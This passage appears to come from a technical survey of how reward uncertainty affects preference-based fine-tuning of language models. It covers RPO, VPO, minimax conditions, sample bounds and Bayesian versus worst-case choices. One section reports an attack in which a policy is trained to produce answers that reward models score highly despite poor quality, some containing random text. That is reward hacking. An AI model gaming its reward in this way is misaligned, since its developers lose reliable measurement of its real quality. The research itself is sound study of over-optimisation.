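Let $\mathcal L(r)$ be the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under reward function $r$, and let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be the baseline policy. The policy to find is

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\alpha\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

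In the minimisation over $r$, a reward function lowers the objective by reducing the policy's advantage over the baseline, but raises it by fitting the data poorly, which increases $\mathcal L(r)$. The adversary weight α determines how much extra loss a given reduction in advantage can offset. With α = 0.01, a reward function that gives the policy an advantage 1 lower than the best fit does can be the minimiser only if its average loss is at most 0.01 higher than the best fit's.

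Now suppose that the order of the two steps doesn't matter, so that $\max_\pi\min_r$ can become $\min_r\max_\pi$. The policy problem is then on the inside, with $r$ held fixed, and it is the standard one. Its solution is $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, with a value of $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ averaged over prompts. Putting this value back leaves a problem in $r$ alone:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathcal L(r)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)]\Big].$$

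The first stage fits this reward, and the second computes $\pi_{\hat r}$ as in the standard pipeline, so the only change is the added term in the fit. $\beta\log Z_r$ is a soft maximum of the reward. It is close to the highest reward of any answer when β is small, and close to the reference policy's average reward when β is large. The added term therefore measures how much a policy could gain over the baseline if $r$ were true, and the fit favours reward functions under which this gain is small.

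Estimating $\log Z_r$ for a language model is awkward, because with a small β a few rare answers with high rewards dominate the sum. The substitution behind DPO removes the problem. Since $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$, the two $\log Z_r$ terms cancel, and after dropping a constant the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\;\; \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\;-\;\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

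The second term is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Liu and colleagues call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). They treat the winning answers in the dataset as samples from the baseline, and since DPO already computes the log-probability of each winner, the extra term adds almost no computation. Several teams had already added such a term to DPO for practical reasons. In the derivation, it follows from letting an adversary choose the reward.

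### What the added term does to the rug data

The effect is easiest to see through the derivative of the added term. Raising the reward of answer $y$ changes $\beta\log Z_r$ at the rate $\pi_r(y)$ and the baseline's reward at the rate $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$, so for one prompt

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r(y)}\;\alpha\Big(\beta\log Z_r-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]\Big)=\alpha\big(\pi_r(y)-\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\big).$$

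The fit lowers the reward of any answer that the resulting policy would give more often than the baseline does. The comparisons counteract this lowering in proportion to their number.

The rug dataset has 1,000 comparisons behind the good answer A and five behind the bleach answer C. The baseline here is the distribution of winning answers, which is 73% A, 27% B and 0.4% C. With β = 0.1, the solutions are:

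| α | Estimated reward of A | Estimated reward of C | A | B | C | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plug-in) | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.66 | −0.32 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Rewards are measured relative to B. At α = 0.01, the estimate for C has fallen by 0.40 and the estimate for A by only 0.01, even though the loss function has no explicit term for uncertainty or the number of comparisons. At α = 1, the adversary also overrides the thousand good comparisons, and the policy moves back towards the baseline, including on B.

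RPO therefore follows the same procedure as the standard pipeline, but at α = 0.01 its policy has little in common with the plug-in policy.

### Why the swap needs a KL term and a convex class

In general $\min_r\max_\pi$ is at least as large as $\max_\pi\min_r$, because choosing second is an advantage. Liu and colleagues use a minimax theorem of Ky Fan from 1953 to show that the two are equal here. On the policy side they need no further assumption: every mixture of two policies is a policy, and the objective is concave in the policy. On the reward side they assume that

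- the class $\mathcal R$ is compact, which rules out rewards that run off to infinity;
- the objective $\phi(\pi,r)$ is convex-like in $r$. For any $r_1$, $r_2$ in the class and any weight $t$ between 0 and 1, the class must contain some $r_3$ with $\phi(\pi,r_3)\le t\,\phi(\pi,r_1)+(1-t)\,\phi(\pi,r_2)$ for all policies at once.

Any convex class meets the second condition, because the logistic loss is convex in $r$ and the rest of the objective is linear in $r$. Linear rewards with a limit on the length of the weight vector meet both conditions.

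Equal values guarantee that the maximin policy is a best response to the fitted reward $\hat r$, meaning that no policy scores higher under $\hat r$. The two-stage procedure needs the converse, that any best response the second stage finds is the maximin policy, and equal values don't guarantee this.

Consider a simple example with one prompt, two answers, and no data loss, baseline or KL term, where the possible rewards are (1, 0), (0, 1) and all mixtures of the two. A policy that gives the first answer with probability $p$ has a worst-case value of $\min(p,1-p)$, so the maximin policy gives each answer half the time and guarantees a value of 0.5. Fitting the reward first means choosing the mixture whose best achievable value is lowest, which is (½, ½). Every policy scores 0.5 under that reward, so the second stage could return "always the first answer", which is optimal for the fitted reward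 but has a worst-case value of 0.

The KL term removes the ties. Suppose the reference policy gives the two answers probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and β = 0.5. The fitted reward is now about (0.15, 0.85), and its only best response is the even mixture, which is again the maximin policy. The same holds in general because $\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has a unique maximiser for every $r$. Adversarial reward training without a KL term doesn't guarantee a unique best response, so it has to handle ties in some other way.

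### What is lost with neural reward models

The class of rewards that a given neural network architecture can express doesn't meet the convexity condition, because the average of two networks' outputs is usually not the output of another network of the same size.

Fitting a reward first can fail in the two-answer example if the mixtures are removed, so that only (1, 0) and (0, 1) remain. The first stage must then pick one of them, say (1, 0). With an even reference policy and β = 0.5, the second stage gives the first answer 88% of the time. If the true reward is (0, 1), that policy earns 0.12 minus a KL penalty of 0.16, for a total of −0.04. Giving each answer half the time would have guaranteed 0.5. The failure occurs even though the KL term makes the best response to the fitted reward unique.

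In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove that this isn't limited to toy cases. Without convexity, DPO with an imitation term no longer has a guarantee based on single-policy coverage, and they conclude that it is not enough to prevent over-optimisation. Their own method instead adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues' theorem on how much data the maximin policy needs does not assume convexity, so the maximin policy keeps its guarantee with a neural reward class, but the two-stage method may compute a different policy. Huang and colleagues' result is also about the worst case over problems, so the two-stage method may still work well on ordinary data. A very large network can nearly reproduce the average of two of its own reward functions, so its reward class may be nearly convex. But a network that large also makes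 the reward class more complex, which weakens the guarantee.

### When the added term changes nothing

Liu and colleagues do not say when their method returns the standard policy, but the answer follows from their formula. At the maximum-likelihood reward the derivative of $\mathcal L$ is zero. (This supposes that the maximum is finite and not at the edge of the class.) That reward therefore stays optimal after the change if the derivative of the added term, $\alpha(\pi_r-\pi_{\text{base}})$, is zero there too. If every answer has its own free reward, this happens exactly when

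$$\pi_{\text{base}}=\hat\pi_{\text{plug-in}}$$

on every prompt. The baseline has to be the very policy that the standard pipeline would produce. For linear rewards a weaker condition is enough: the two policies need only have the same average features.

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, study nearly the same method for linear rewards, and a step in one of their proofs supports this. With α rescaled to match an average loss, they show that

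$$\|\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{ML}}\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;\alpha\,(3+e^{C})\,\big\|\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\phi]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[\phi]\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}+2C\sqrt\lambda,$$

where $C$ limits the length of the weight vector and $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy. The distance from the maximum-likelihood fit shrinks with α and with the gap between the learned policy and the baseline. The last part comes from the small constant λ in the matrix.

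A plug-in baseline makes the method pointless because no adversary can make a policy score worse than itself. In the rug example, the baseline and the "robust" policy would both recommend bleach 66% of the time. Such a baseline also tends to have poor coverage.

The usual baselines are far from this. Suppose both answers in each comparison come from the reference policy and reward differences are small. To first order, an answer with reward $\delta$ above average is then about $1+\delta/2$ times as common among the winners as under the reference policy, while the plug-in policy multiplies its probability by about $1+\delta/\beta$. The two factors agree at $\beta = 2$. Liu and colleagues trained their main models with $\beta = 0.01$ and $0.05$, which makes the plug-in policy much more extreme than the distribution of winners.

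The added term also becomes negligible when α is small enough, and the theory sets α in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons. If β stays fixed and the number of comparisons of each kind grows at the same rate, the shift in the estimated rewards shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, the same rate as the sampling error, so the robust and plug-in policies converge to each other.

Both provisos matter:

- Liu and colleagues' theorem sets β to $1/\sqrt N$ as well. The policy depends on $r/\beta$, so a reward shift of order $1/\sqrt N$ divided by a β of the same order need not vanish. The two policies can keep differing as the dataset grows.
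- Some answers may stay rare however large the dataset becomes. Suppose the rug dataset had 100,000 comparisons of A with B, with the same win rate, and still only the five of C. At $\alpha=1/\sqrt N\approx0.003$ and β = 0.1, the robust policy recommends bleach 0.2% of the time, and the plug-in policy still does so 66% of the time.

The size of the change depends on α relative to the share of comparisons that support the answer in question, so a small α does not guarantee a small change.

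### How much data the maximin policy needs

The finite-sample theorem of Liu and colleagues concerns true expected reward, without a KL penalty. It assumes that the class contains the true reward and that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$. With α of order $1/\sqrt N$ and $\beta=1/\sqrt N$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\,\iota}{4\sqrt N}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt N}$$

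for any target policy $\pi$ that the data cover. Here $\iota=\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}$ grows slowly with the complexity $\mathcal N$ of the reward class. $C_\pi$ is Zhan and colleagues' coverage coefficient for $\pi$ and the baseline, so again only these two policies need coverage.

The proof follows the same lines as that of Zhu and colleagues, with the data loss in place of a confidence set. Before α is fixed, the bound has the form

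$$\frac{C_\pi^2\,\alpha}{8\kappa^2}+\frac{3\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{\alpha N}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{(1+e^R)^2}.$$

A larger α increases the first part because the adversary can distort the value of the target policy. A smaller α increases the second part because the adversary may be too weak to correct an overestimate. If $C_\pi$ were known, the best α would make the sum grow in proportion to $C_\pi$. The square appears in the theorem because α has to be chosen without knowing $C_\pi$.

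The theorem is useful for its rate and its coverage condition, but its constants are too large for the bound to predict anything about a real model. For $R=5$, $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 22,000. The KL part can be large too. If the target always gives one particular 200-token answer, and the reference policy gives each token a probability of about 37%, the divergence is about 200, which adds 0.8 to the bound with 60,000 comparisons.

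In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) object that the guarantee requires a baseline that the data cover well, which is often unavailable. Their example is UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose answers come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. Someone who trains a small model on it cannot compute the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its answers, and the small model's own reference policy may produce quite different answers.

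The objection is strong if the baseline is the reference policy, but weaker if the baseline is the winning answers, as Liu and colleagues choose in practice. The imitation loss needs only samples from the baseline, not probabilities, and the dataset already contains the winning answers. Each winner is one of the two answers in its pair, so no answer can be more than twice as common among the winners as in the whole dataset. We must still assume that the data cover the target policy, which nobody can check. A weak reference model can also make the KL part of the bound large, because it would rarely generate the best answers in the data.

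### The three-answer example

Liu and colleagues illustrate RPO with an example that they take from earlier work on DPO. There are three answers, a, b and c, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset is a single comparison, which a won against b. The DPO loss is

$$\log\!\Big(1+\big(\pi(b)/\pi(a)\big)^\beta\Big),$$

which approaches its minimum of zero as $\pi(b)$ goes to zero, whatever positive value $\pi(a)$ has. A policy that gives a and c half the time each is therefore a solution, although c is the worst answer. RPO also maximises $\log\pi(a)$, and its solution is always to give a.

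The example shows that the DPO loss leaves c undetermined, but it overstates the advantage of RPO. Simply imitating the winner would give the same policy without an adversary. With these rewards, b would win the comparison 38% of the time, and in those cases RPO would always give b. If each answer had its own parameter, gradient descent on the DPO loss from the reference policy would raise a's parameter, lower b's and leave c's unchanged, so a would end up with nearly all the probability. The bad solution is a real risk in a neural network, where changing the score of one answer also changes the scores of others.

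### Experiments with 7-billion-parameter models

For their main test, Liu and colleagues retrained two chat models from the Zephyr series, each with about 7 billion parameters. One builds on Mistral and uses about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and the other builds on Gemma and uses a mixed dataset of about 7,000 comparisons. DPO and RPO had the same settings except for RPO's imitation term (α = 0.005). On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 reports how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from GPT-4. It also reports a version of this rate that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

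| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, reference | 5.088 | 7.19% | 4.69% |
| Mistral, DPO | 7.278 | 21.15% | 17.27% |
| Mistral, RPO | 7.381 | 23.28% | 21.01% |
| Gemma, reference | 7.266 | 8.35% | 4.61% |
| Gemma, DPO | 7.688 | 15.36% | 13.69% |
| Gemma, RPO | 7.916 | 15.51% | 13.85% |

RPO scores highest in every comparison, but DPO alone achieves most of the gain over the reference model. RPO's clearest improvement over DPO is for the Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2, where the difference for the Gemma model is less than 0.2 points. In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4, RPO had a win rate against DPO of 56% for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. With so few prompts, a 95% interval around 56% runs from about 48% to 64%.

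A variant that averages the imitation loss over tokens scored higher than DPO on grade-school mathematics (49.9% against 45.3%) and about the same on the harder science questions and the standard version of a programming test.

Liu and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of the winning answers during training. DPO lowers it steadily, because its loss depends only on the difference between winner and loser and can fall while both become less likely. RPO lowers it much less. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reduced over-optimisation, but RPO's imitation term directly rewards a higher log-probability for the winning answers, so we would expect the same result even if the answers had not improved. A more direct test would compare estimated with true reward during training, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model.

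The imitation term is weak at first. The DPO gradient pushes up the winner's probability with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_{\text{loser}}-\hat r_{\text{winner}})$, and the imitation term does so with a weight of αβ. At the start of training, the DPO weight is 0.5β and the imitation weight is 0.005β, a hundred times smaller. The two become equal when the winner's estimated reward exceeds the loser's by about 5.3. RPO therefore behaves like DPO until it has fitted a comparison very closely, and then mainly imitates the winner.

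### The same term with the opposite sign

Mei and colleagues arrived at almost the same method independently, and their version makes its connection with exploration clear. Let $J^\star(r)=\max_\pi\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\}$ be the best regularised value that any policy could reach if $r$ were true. Their method, value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), fits

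$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\;\ell(r)-s\,\alpha\,J^\star(r),$$

where $\ell$ is the summed negative log-likelihood. With $s=-1$ the fit prefers reward functions that promise little, which is pessimism and suits a fixed dataset. With $s=+1$ it prefers reward functions that promise a lot, which is optimism and suits developers who can collect new comparisons.

Instead of subtracting a baseline, Mei and colleagues require the average reward under a fixed calibration policy to be zero. Under that constraint,

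$$J^\star(r)=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

and the method again becomes DPO plus one term. The pessimistic version pulls the policy towards the calibration answers and the optimistic version pushes it away from them. In their offline experiment with language models, the calibration answers are the correct ones. Online, they use the losing answers.

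The sign also decides whether convexity matters. The pessimistic method maximises an objective over policies and minimises it over rewards, so the order of the two steps matters. With the sign reversed, the method minimises over both, and the order of two minimisations never affects the result. This helps explain why the optimistic online method has guarantees for general policy classes without the convexity that the pessimistic method needs, a contrast that Huang and colleagues call surprising.

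For linear rewards and a fixed dataset, Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall in regularised value falls as $1/\sqrt N$ when $\alpha=\sqrt N$. Because their loss is a sum rather than an average, this $\alpha$ equals a weight of $1/\sqrt N$ per comparison, the same order as in RPO. Their bound is weaker than Liu and colleagues' in one respect. Besides the coverage of the optimal policy, it depends on the feature gap between the learned policy and the calibration policy, measured in a norm that is larger where there is less data. If the learned policy moves in a direction that no comparison covers, this extra term can grow with $N$, and the bound then gives no useful guarantee.

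In the offline experiment, Mei and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, pairing the correct answer with each wrong one. DPO's accuracy fell after about 1,000 of 3,000 training steps, while VPO's stayed level. Since the calibration answers were the correct ones, the added term amounts to supervised training on the right answer. The experiment compared VPO with DPO and one other preference method, but not with supervised training alone, so we can't tell how much the preference part contributed.

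The online results for VPO and DPO are closer. The experiments started from the same Mistral-based reference model that Liu and colleagues used, and consisted of three rounds of training with new comparisons labelled by another model. The best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 22.53% for optimistic VPO and 22.19% for DPO. The best MT-Bench scores were 7.62 for VPO and 7.55 for DPO. VPO reached its best win rate in the first round, when DPO was at 20.53%, but by the third round DPO was slightly ahead (22.19% against 22.15%).

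## In which cases does allowing for reward uncertainty leave the standard policy unchanged?

Suppose the reference policy gives each of three answers a third of the time, their estimated rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 1.5, and β = 0.5. The effect of subtracting a penalty for uncertainty depends on how the penalty varies between the answers:

| Penalties | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
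| none (plug-in policy) | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 each | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| a quarter of each reward | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The closed-form policy explains the pattern. With a penalty $u(x,y)$, the log-odds between any two answers are

$$\log\frac{\pi_u(y\mid x)}{\pi_u(y'\mid x)}=\log\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y'\mid x)}-\frac{u(x,y)-u(x,y')}{\beta},$$

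where $\hat\pi$ is the plug-in policy. The two policies are therefore identical exactly when the penalty is the same for every answer to a prompt.

### Equal penalties

A penalty that depends only on the prompt leaves the standard policy unchanged, by the second lemma of Rafailov and colleagues. The penalty can be large for an obscure medical question and small for a familiar one, because it lowers the reward of every answer to the same question equally. For example, Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty for Gaussian reward uncertainty equal to the variance divided by 2β, which cancels if all answers to a prompt have the same variance.

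Rewards can be inaccurate even when their penalties are equal. With a flat prior, if each estimate in the example had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, there would be a 24% chance that answer 1 is really better than answer 3. Pessimism with equal penalties would still leave the policy unchanged.

The cancellation is exact for the optimal policy, but training can still change the policy in practice. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model that gives every answer the same score produces a zero gradient. But when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with all rewards set to zero, most of its benchmark scores fell a little. They attribute this to the critic, a second network that predicts rewards during training and is inaccurate at first.

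### Penalties that rise in proportion to the reward

Now let the penalty be $u=k\,\hat r+c(x)$ with $k$ below 1. The adjusted reward is $(1-k)\,\hat r-c(x)$, the second part cancels, and

$$\pi_u(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta/(1-k)}\right).$$

If the penalty is a fraction $k$ of the estimated reward, the resulting policy is the plug-in policy with a KL coefficient of β/(1−k). For example, a penalty of a quarter of the reward has the same effect as raising β from 0.5 to 0.67. Developers usually try several values of β anyway, so they would find this policy without estimating uncertainty. At $k=1$ the policy is the reference policy, and above 1 it would favour the answers with the lowest estimated rewards. If $k$ differs between prompts, the penalty acts like a separate β for each prompt, which no single value can reproduce.

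Some training algorithms remove even the change in β. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average reward. A proportional penalty doesn't change these scores.

Part of the apparent robustness may come from shrinking the rewards, which has a similar effect to raising β. Yan and colleagues use a reward model with five output heads and take the lowest of the five scores as the worst case. They argue that this helps by narrowing the range of rewards, which brings training closer to training with a constant reward. To test this, they replaced the scores with random draws from a standard normal distribution. Benchmark results fell less with the lowest of five draws than with single draws. The lowest of five draws has a standard deviation of about 0.67, compared with 1 for a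 single draw, so making β one and a half times as large would weaken the random signal by about as much.

The main experiment mixes the lowest score with the score of the most confident head. After 800 training steps, the two best mixtures had average accuracies about 2% higher than the confident head alone. The experiment varied the mixing weight, not β, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a larger β would have achieved.

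### Policies without a KL term

Without a KL term, the plug-in policy always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward, so a penalty changes the policy only if it changes which answer ranks first. Penalties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 lower the three rewards from 1.0, 0.8 and 1.5 to 0.9, 0.7 and 1.0. Answer 3 still ranks first, so the policy stays the same. With a KL term weighted by β = 0.5, the same penalties reduce the probability of answer 3 from 62% to 42%.

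Raising the last penalty to 0.9 gives answer 1 the highest penalized reward, so the policy without a KL term switches to it completely. Best-of-n sampling falls between policies with and without a KL term. It does not depend on the size of the reward gaps, but it does depend on the whole ranking, since the top answer may not be in the sample.

### How a baseline changes the result

The worst case over an uncertainty set can also amount to an equal penalty. Suppose each estimated reward may be wrong by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. The worst case for a policy's expected reward is that every estimate is ε too high:

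$$\min_{|r-\hat r|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E_\pi[r]=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\varepsilon .$$

Every policy loses the same amount, so the maximin policy is the plug-in policy however large ε is.

Measuring the policy's advantage over the reference policy gives a different worst case. The reward of each answer now has the weight $\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which can be positive or negative, and

$$\min_{|r-\hat r|\le\varepsilon}\sum_y(\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}})\,r=\sum_y(\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\hat r-\varepsilon\sum_y|\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}}|=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]-2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

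The total variation distance (TV) between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their answer probabilities. It equals the share of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other. In the worst case, rewards are ε lower for answers that the policy gives more often than the reference policy does, and ε higher for answers that it gives less often.

Adding the KL penalty and setting the derivatives to zero gives

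$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=S_\varepsilon\big(\hat r(y)-c\big),$$

where $S_\varepsilon$ moves a number towards zero by ε, stopping at zero, and the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three answers this gives:

| ε | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
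| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 0.35 or more | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When ε is 0.35 or more, which is at least half the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, the policy equals the reference policy. At ε = 0.2, answer 1 already has exactly its reference probability, because its reward is too close to $c$ for the estimate to show whether the policy should give it more or less often. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the same behaviour in robot-style tasks. A policy that is robust relative to a demonstrator imitates the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and departs from it where the reward is clear.

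The version with a baseline suits comparison data better because, without a baseline, the worst case only shifts all rewards equally, which changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy. As with RPO, though, a plug-in baseline would return the plug-in policy.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, show the difference on a small grid. A demonstrator walks to the exit over white cells only, which leaves the penalty for red cells unclear. Some starting points have a shortcut through red. They sampled 2,000 reward functions that fit the demonstration. The policy for the average reward takes the shortcut. A policy that maximises its average total reward over the worst 5% of reward functions crosses a single red cell, because white cells may carry a high penalty too. When they measure reward relative to the demonstrator, the policy avoids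 red completely. A high penalty on white cells would lower the demonstrator's reward as well, so red is the main remaining risk.

### When the uncertainty set shrinks to a point

If only one reward function is consistent with the data, the worst case is that function, and every robust method returns the plug-in policy. The same is true if the reward functions in the set differ only by a function of the prompt. If the reward errors are at most ε, the odds between any two answers differ from the plug-in odds by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$, even with a baseline. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.5, this is a difference of at most about 4%. For the same ε and β = 0.01, one of the values that Liu and colleagues used to train RPO, the factor could be as high as 7.4.

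The set has to shrink for every answer that matters to the policy, including answers that are rare in the data.

### Do real penalties cancel?

Newer reward models estimate uncertainty separately for each answer. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes models that give upper and lower confidence bounds for every pair of prompt and answer. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a method that predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer, compares it with the distributions for recently sampled answers, and subtracts a penalty based on that comparison. In these designs, the penalty can differ between answers to the same prompt.

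Evidence on how much uncertainty penalties differ between responses in practice is indirect. The reward models in *Helping or Herding?* disagree, but this doesn't show that the penalties would differ, because independent errors of equal size would also produce disagreement and would lead to equal penalties.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same labels from a "gold" reward model, using different random seeds. They then measured how the gap between the two models' scores correlated with the gold score, which stood in for true quality. The correlation was −0.05 for answers from the starting language model and −0.70 for answers from a policy trained to write answers that one reward model scores high and the other scores low.

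The target model gave both sets of answers similar scores, so its estimated reward doesn't determine its uncertainty, as it would have to if the penalty were proportional to the reward. The penalty may not cancel among ordinary answers either. If it varies independently of quality, it moves the policy at random, and Bukharin and colleagues warn that it may add noise to training.

The strong correlation is partly a product of the design, because the policy searched for answers that the second model scored poorly, and that model was trained on the gold labels. Both correlations also pool answers to different prompts. Still, optimisation can find answers with high scores and high uncertainty. The same attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one of them with 340 billion parameters. Some high-scoring answers had no punctuation or contained random text in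 the middle.

In the example, the two penalties of 0.1 are for ordinary answers, and the penalty of 0.9 is for an answer of this kind. Equal penalties are most plausible while the policy produces only ordinary answers, and become less plausible as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

### The posterior mean

A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it with the comparisons. If the aim is the highest expected reward, the spread of the resulting posterior doesn't matter:

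$$\mathbb E_{r}\Big[\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]=\mathbb E_\pi[\bar r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \bar r=\mathbb E[r\mid\text{data}].$$

This holds because expected reward is linear in $r$, and the KL term doesn't contain $r$. Suppose answer 3's reward is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5. Its mean is 1.5, so the policy still gives that answer 62% of the time. A worst-case method would use 0.5 and give that answer 18% of the time.

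Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for programs that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour: the optimal policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss of any policy. They state this for several ways of combining losses across states, but the linearity argument only covers adding them up. The result applies to a single final choice. A program that can collect more comparisons may have reason to try answer 3, because what it learns could improve later choices.

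A risk-neutral Bayesian therefore follows the standard procedure of estimating one reward function and maximising it. But the posterior mean isn't the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the two can lead to different policies. Take the two answers compared with a stock answer R earlier, where A won 700 of 1,000 comparisons and B won 3 of 3. Their estimated advantages over R depend on the prior:

| Estimate | A | B |
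| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.85 | infinite |
| Posterior mean, all win rates equally likely beforehand | 0.85 | 1.83 |
| Posterior mean, normal prior with standard deviation 1 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Posterior mean, normal prior with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

The last prior makes large advantages over R unlikely. Under it, a risk-neutral Bayesian picks A because three comparisons are too few to show that B is exceptional, not because of any aversion to uncertainty. For A, which has a thousand comparisons, the prior hardly matters, so the posterior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate nearly agree.

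When the data are equally good for every answer to a prompt, the prior may shrink all the reward estimates by about the same factor, and the resulting policy is close to the plug-in policy with a larger β. The factors differ if some answers have better data than others.

Some methods called Bayesian give estimates other than the posterior mean. Reward training with weight decay finds roughly the most probable reward function, which Ramachandran and Amir argue is less representative than the mean when the posterior has several peaks. Hahami and colleagues derive another Bayesian rule by treating the policy as a posterior. This rule raises the reward of uncertain answers, so it is more optimistic than the posterior mean.

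### Expected utility or the worst case?

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether uncertainty should affect choices beyond its effect on the mean. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, article 1989) starts from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball. Many don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn.

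No single probability explains this, because it would have to make both black and red less than 50% likely in the second urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people have too little information to form one prior, so they consider a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility across that set. This kind of preference is called ambiguity aversion.

In reward learning, the unknown mix of balls corresponds to the unknown reward function, and a bet corresponds to a policy. Someone with one prior uses its posterior mean, while someone with a set of priors maximises the lowest of their posterior means, which is a maximin objective. A person who can't decide between the two normal priors in the table would give B a worst-case advantage of 0.32 and choose A, although B has the higher mean under one of the priors.

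Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a few conditions on preferences are together equivalent to this rule. Expected utility requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses their order. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option's payoff is certain. This weaker condition allows for hedging. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on black or red in the second urn gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the proportion of black to red. The condition also helps explain why subtracting a baseline can change the maximin policy. Subtracting a fixed amount from every policy's value preserves their order, but a baseline policy's value depends on the reward function.

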